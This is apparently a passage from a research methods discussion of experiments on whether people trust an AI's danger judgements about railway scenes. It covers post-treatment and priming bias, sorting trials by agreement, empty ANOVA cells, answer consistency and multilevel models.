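
### Why these results do not settle the question of danger

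Someone can accept all these findings and still believe that danger has no single correct answer. In each experiment, the researchers knew which box held more dots or which statement was a lie, so they could tell when participants had accepted an error. A participant who accepts "not dangerous" for the walker on the track shows false trust only if "dangerous" is the correct answer, which is the point in dispute.

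The distance limit in a safety rule affects false trust as well as the reliance measures. Suppose a participant accepts 40 decisions of "not dangerous", half for empty tracks and half for scenes with someone on the track 60 metres away. False trust is 50% if the limit is 80 metres and zero if it is 40 metres. The experiments with dots and exam problems can't show which limit to use.

People may also judge an AI differently when the task is a matter of opinion. Honeycutt and colleagues found that correcting a system lowered people's estimates of its accuracy when the task had an objectively correct answer, whether or not the system improved in response. They found no such effect when the corrections expressed subjective opinions. A pattern found in one kind of task therefore may not carry over to the other.

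A railway study could still test how closely agreement follows accuracy on questions that have a correct answer. Researchers know whether a person is in the picture, and with enough records they could estimate how often trains hit people in similar positions. They could then check whether participants accept an AI's claims about either more often when the claims are true. But where people differ only in their thresholds, as Clara and David do, there is no accuracy to compare their agreement with until someone chooses a threshold.

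## What sorting trials by participants' answers does to the statistics

In the concept-image study, Müller chose the pictures, the AI's decisions and the concept images, but the participants determined which trials counted as agreement. A difference between agreement and disagreement trials is therefore harder to interpret than a difference between two kinds of concept images. People who agree may be looking at different scenes from people who disagree, or may be more generous.

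### What participants had seen when they answered

Because Müller asked about the decision first, the concept images could not affect agreement. Suppose the question had come after the images. With good images, ten people accept a decision. Five rate the AI at 90, and five who have doubts rate it at 60. Poor images lower everyone's rating by 20 points and lead the five doubters to reject the decision. The average among people who accept it falls from 75 to 70, so the poor images seem to lower ratings by five points instead of 20.

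Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, call this *post-treatment bias*. Asking first instead risks *priming bias*, where the question changes how people respond to what follows. In one of their examples, researchers in Kenya wanted to know whether a campaign speech about land worked better on voters who felt insecure about their land rights. The speech could itself make voters feel insecure and so affect answers given afterwards, but asking beforehand could change how they heard the speech.

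Priming may also have affected Müller's participants. Someone who has just pressed "incorrect decision" may weigh the decision more heavily in the rating, which would widen the gap between agreement and disagreement.

Blackwell and colleagues calculate how far priming can shift a measured interaction. For a yes-or-no outcome, they assume that the early question can push responses in only one direction. If it changes the responses of at most a share *θ* of people, the true interaction lies within 2*θ* of the measured one. Suppose researchers counted ratings of 50 or more as favourable, and good images raised the share of favourable ratings by 40 percentage points under agreement and 20 under disagreement. Priming could explain all of this 20-point difference only if the question had changed at least 10% of responses.

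When participants answered, the AI's decision was already on the screen, but the concept images were not. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured how seeing an AI's conclusions early influences people's answers. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's conclusions from the start, and eight gave their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start reported that finding in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for the others. The gap was nine percentage points for findings on which radiologists were likely to disagree and almost zero for the rest. It was only two points for findings that were critical to the animal's health.

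With so few radiologists, these gaps are uncertain, but they suggest that an AI's decision mainly sways people in doubtful cases. Suppose 100 people judge the walker on the track. Seventy-five firmly believe the scene is dangerous, 15 firmly believe it is not, and ten are undecided and accept whatever the AI decides. When people agree with the AI, those with firm views rate it 90 and the undecided rate it 60.

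| AI's decision | People who agree | Undecided people among them | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 85 | 10 (12%) | 86.5 |
| "Not dangerous" | 25 | 10 (40%) | 78.0 |

People seem to rate the AI 8.5 points higher for "dangerous", although nobody who agrees with both decisions rates them differently. The gap arises only because undecided people make up a larger share of the smaller group.

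People may also accept a decision because rejecting it means more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Müller avoided this problem because both buttons led to the same rating and written questions.

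### How agreement becomes entangled with the scene

Take a participant who considers three of the six scenes dangerous. For each kind of concept images, this participant's 12 trials divide as follows:

| AI's decision | Participant agrees | Participant disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 3 dangerous scenes | 3 harmless scenes |
| "Not dangerous" | 3 harmless scenes | 3 dangerous scenes |

Each column contains three dangerous and three harmless scenes, because Müller paired every kind of scene with both decisions. But within a row, the two columns share no scenes. When the AI decides "dangerous", comparing agreement with disagreement might mean comparing scenes of people on the tracks with scenes of people on a platform.

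Suppose agreement adds 40 points to a rating, and a scene the participant considers dangerous adds 10 whatever the AI decides. The gap between agreement and disagreement will be 50 points when the AI decides "dangerous" and 30 when it decides "not dangerous". The average of the two is the correct 40, but a researcher who looked at each decision separately might conclude that people care more about agreeing with a warning.

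Recruiting more participants would not solve this, because researchers can't vary a participant's view of the scene while holding constant both the AI's decision and whether the participant agrees with it. Anyone who disagrees with "not dangerous", for example, presumably thinks the scene is dangerous, so the decision and the agreement together reveal the participant's view.

They can, however, rearrange Müller's averages by how participants saw the scene. Each figure below gives equal weight to agreement and disagreement.

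| Concept images | Scenes that participants saw as dangerous | Scenes that participants saw as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Generalised | 52.1 | 57.4 |
| Wrong action | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Wrong relation | 44.5 | 35.3 |
| Irrelevant | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| *Average* | *49.0* | *49.4* |

The overall averages are almost identical, so the scene can't explain much of the 41-point gap between agreement and disagreement. But the scene did matter for some kinds of concept images. Müller found that the effect of the images depended on the combination of agreement and decision (p < 0.001), which in this design is the same as depending on whether participants saw the scene as dangerous.

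This gives another possible explanation for the low ratings of wrong-relation images when participants agreed that a scene was "not dangerous". The images may have seemed to contradict the decision, but they may instead have been a poorer match for the harmless scenes. When the AI called a scene "dangerous" and participants thought it harmless, pictures of people near the tracks would have fitted the decision, yet wrong-relation images were not rated significantly higher than irrelevant ones (21.7 and 18.3). This evidence is only suggestive, because the low ratings under disagreement leave little room for differences.

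### Small cells and empty ones

Each participant saw six trials for every combination of decision and concept images. Sorting by agreement divides each set of six into two cells with an average of three trials each, and the split can easily be five to one. If a participant's ratings within a cell have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 8.2 points for six trials, 11.5 for three and 20 for one.

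Müller used a repeated-measures *analysis of variance* (ANOVA), a standard test of whether averages differ between conditions. It used one average per participant per cell and weighted them all equally, whether they came from one trial or five. It also required a value in every cell, but two of the 660 values (33 participants with 20 cells each) were missing because two participants had never disagreed with the AI in one condition. Müller filled each gap with the other participants' average for that cell.

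Extreme views of danger probably don't explain these gaps. Someone who thought every scene was dangerous would never disagree with "dangerous" and never agree with "not dangerous", which would leave ten cells empty.

Filling a gap with the average of the other 32 participants leaves the cell's average unchanged. If the missing participant would have given a rating of *x* and the others average *m*, the true average would have been

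*m* + (*x* − *m*) / 33

The lowest average under disagreement was 14.4, so even a missing rating of 100 would have raised a cell's average by only 2.6 points. Filling in the cell's average for a missing rating also makes the ratings look slightly more uniform, so the standard error for that cell comes out about 3% too small. Neither error could produce the large effects in the study, though a borderline result is worth rechecking. Dropping the two participants would have avoided the need to fill in values, but it would also have discarded 38 real ratings.

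### Answers in the wrong group

Researchers who study unconscious perception face a similar problem when they select trials by what participants report. *Regressive research* describes a motion perception experiment that kept only trials with the lowest of four awareness ratings. Some low ratings are mistakes, so people may have noticed the motion in some of the selected trials. *Progressing, not regressing* explains that such trials can make it look as though people were influenced by something they had not noticed.

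Some of Müller's "disagree" trials may likewise come from participants who really accepted the decision. This could help explain why concept images still made a difference under disagreement (20.5 points between precise and irrelevant images, against 41.3 under agreement). Suppose the images had no effect on people who truly disagreed, but a share *m* of the trials in each group belonged in the other. If *E* is the effect under true agreement, then

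(1 − *m*)*E* = 41.3 and *mE* = 20.5

which gives *E* = 61.8 and *m* = 0.33. A third of the answers would have to be wrong, which seems far too many for a simple yes-or-no question. The images therefore probably did matter to people who disagreed, even if mistaken answers exaggerated how much.

### Asking about the scene before showing the AI's decision

Researchers could borrow from the two-stage design and ask "Is this scene dangerous?" before revealing the AI's decision. Comparing each participant's answer with that decision would measure agreement before the decision could influence it. They could still ask afterwards whether the AI decided correctly, to see how many participants accept a decision that contradicts their own answer.

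Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's need not take much time. In the X-ray study, Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists spent about as long on each image whether or not they answered first (189 and 191 seconds on average). But those who answered first revised only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, and they found the AI less useful. Asking first may therefore change the performance ratings that researchers want to explain.

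People can also be much more willing to revise an estimate than a yes-or-no answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked participants for numerical estimates in pathology before and after seeing an AI's advice. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure. If participants in a railway study estimated the chance of a collision instead of answering yes or no, it would be especially important to sort trials by the estimates they gave before seeing the advice.

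To find out whether the early question changes the ratings, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to answer it before the AI's decision and half afterwards. The researchers in Kenya did this with their question about land, but found a statistically significant interaction only when they combined the two halves. A railway study would need more participants for the same reason. Researchers could also collect judgements of all the pictures in an earlier session. Blackwell and colleagues cite political experiments in which this gave similar results to asking just before the treatment, but they warn against assuming the same of other studies.

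### Showing the same picture twice

Repeating pictures would show how often participants change their answers. Abercrombie et al. (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the railway participants were equally inconsistent, and each answer had an independent chance *e* of departing from their usual view, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.25, so *e* is about 15%. Assuming that ratings follow participants' usual view even when their answers depart from it, the true effects would be about 46 and 16 points, rather than the measured 41.3 and 20.5.

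How often people change their answers will depend on the task. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five people scored 60 images a second time. Each person's two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people's scores. People were fairly consistent for images chosen to be ambiguous, but far from perfectly so.

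Repetition takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that it can also make people careless or tired. Müller's sessions already lasted up to two and a half hours. Repeating 12 of the 60 pictures would increase the number of trials by a fifth and still give a rough estimate of consistency.

In the follow-up by Müller and Klausing, participants saw each of the 64 combinations of picture and concept images twice, once with each decision. A participant with a settled view should accept exactly one of the two decisions.

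| Answer to "dangerous" | Answer to "not dangerous" | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | The participant sees the scene as dangerous |
| Incorrect | Correct | The participant sees the scene as harmless |
| Correct | Correct | A change of mind, or a habit of accepting decisions |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | A change of mind, or a habit of rejecting decisions |

Comparing how often participants accept both of the AI's opposite decisions about a scene with how often they reject both can separate changes of mind from a habit of accepting. Suppose a participant thinks a scene is dangerous with probability *p* each time, independently of the AI. The chance of accepting both decisions is *p*(1 − *p*), and so is the chance of rejecting both. Random changes of mind should therefore produce equal numbers of each. If someone gives consistent answers for 50 pictures, accepts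 both decisions for 12 and rejects both for two, random changes of mind are a poor explanation for the difference between 12 and two.

A habit of accepting would not be surprising. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) examined 1,575 students' answers to true-or-false questions in classroom polls. On average, they chose "true" 59.5% of the time, although "false" was the correct answer to 54.6% of the questions.

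Showing both decisions also helps to balance the cells. Müller and Klausing had 16 combinations of features, with eight trials in each. For each combination, a consistent participant would agree with the decision in four trials and disagree in four, and the same pictures would appear in both groups. No cell would be empty, and differences between scenes could not explain the gap between agreement and disagreement.

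In this design, participants have already seen the concept images for a picture by its second showing, so the images could influence whether they agree. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first showings, which halves the data. Participants may also notice that the AI has called the same scene both "dangerous" and "not dangerous", and trust it less.

### Using a multilevel model

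A *multilevel model*, also called a mixed-effects model, analyses individual trials instead of each participant's averages. For participant *i* and picture *j*, a simple version is

rating*ᵢⱼ* = effects of the conditions + *uᵢ* + *vⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

The conditions here include agreement, the AI's decision, the concept images and their interactions. The term *uᵢ* is how generous participant *i* is in general, *vⱼ* is how favourably people respond to picture *j*, and *eᵢⱼ* is the remaining variation. The model can also let the effect of agreement differ between participants.

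A mixed-effects model doesn't require researchers to fill in missing values, because a participant who never disagreed in one condition still contributes all their other trials. It also gives less weight to an average that rests on a single trial, and it treats both the people and the pictures as samples. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* points out that a standard ANOVA can treat only one of these as a sample, usually the people. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that if researchers average over the pictures, their conclusions may hold only for the pictures they used.

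The concept-image study faces that risk because it showed every picture with only one kind of concept images and one decision, which left six pictures for each combination. If the pictures with precise concept images happened to be clearer than the others, their ratings might be higher for that reason. A multilevel model would account for this uncertainty, but reducing it would require more pictures or a different pairing of pictures and concept images for each participant.

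Six scenes are also very few for estimating how much scenes vary in general. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends at least five groups, because with fewer the estimated variation can come out as zero. The harm may be limited, since Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having few groups did not strongly affect the estimates of the main effects. Müller chose the six scenes to range from walking on the tracks to sitting on a bench, so it makes more sense to estimate each scene's effect separately and treat only the 60 pictures as a sample.

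The statistical model can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the scene. If it includes agreement, the decision and their interaction, those terms already contain all the information about whether the participant saw the scene as dangerous.

### Reporting both standards

Researchers can also report ratings separately by whether the AI's decision matched the reference answer and whether the participant agreed with the AI. Readers can then compare ratings for the AI's wrong and right decisions that participants accepted.

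The reference answers should come from a rule, or from people who have not seen the AI's decisions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked groups of five people to label the themes in quotes from community conversations. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when working without help, and 81% to 87% when shown those labels as suggestions. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, when the reference answers came from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels had not changed.

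Sorting by both standards makes the cells even smaller. The concept-image study had 1,980 trials before exclusions, and the AI would be wrong in 990 of them whichever scenes counted as dangerous. If participants accepted a fifth of the wrong decisions, there would be 198 such trials, or six per participant. Each participant would then have an average of 0.6 trials for each of the ten combinations of decision and concept images. An ANOVA on each participant's averages would be impossible, and even a multilevel model could estimate little more than the overall difference between accepting a right decision and accepting a wrong one.
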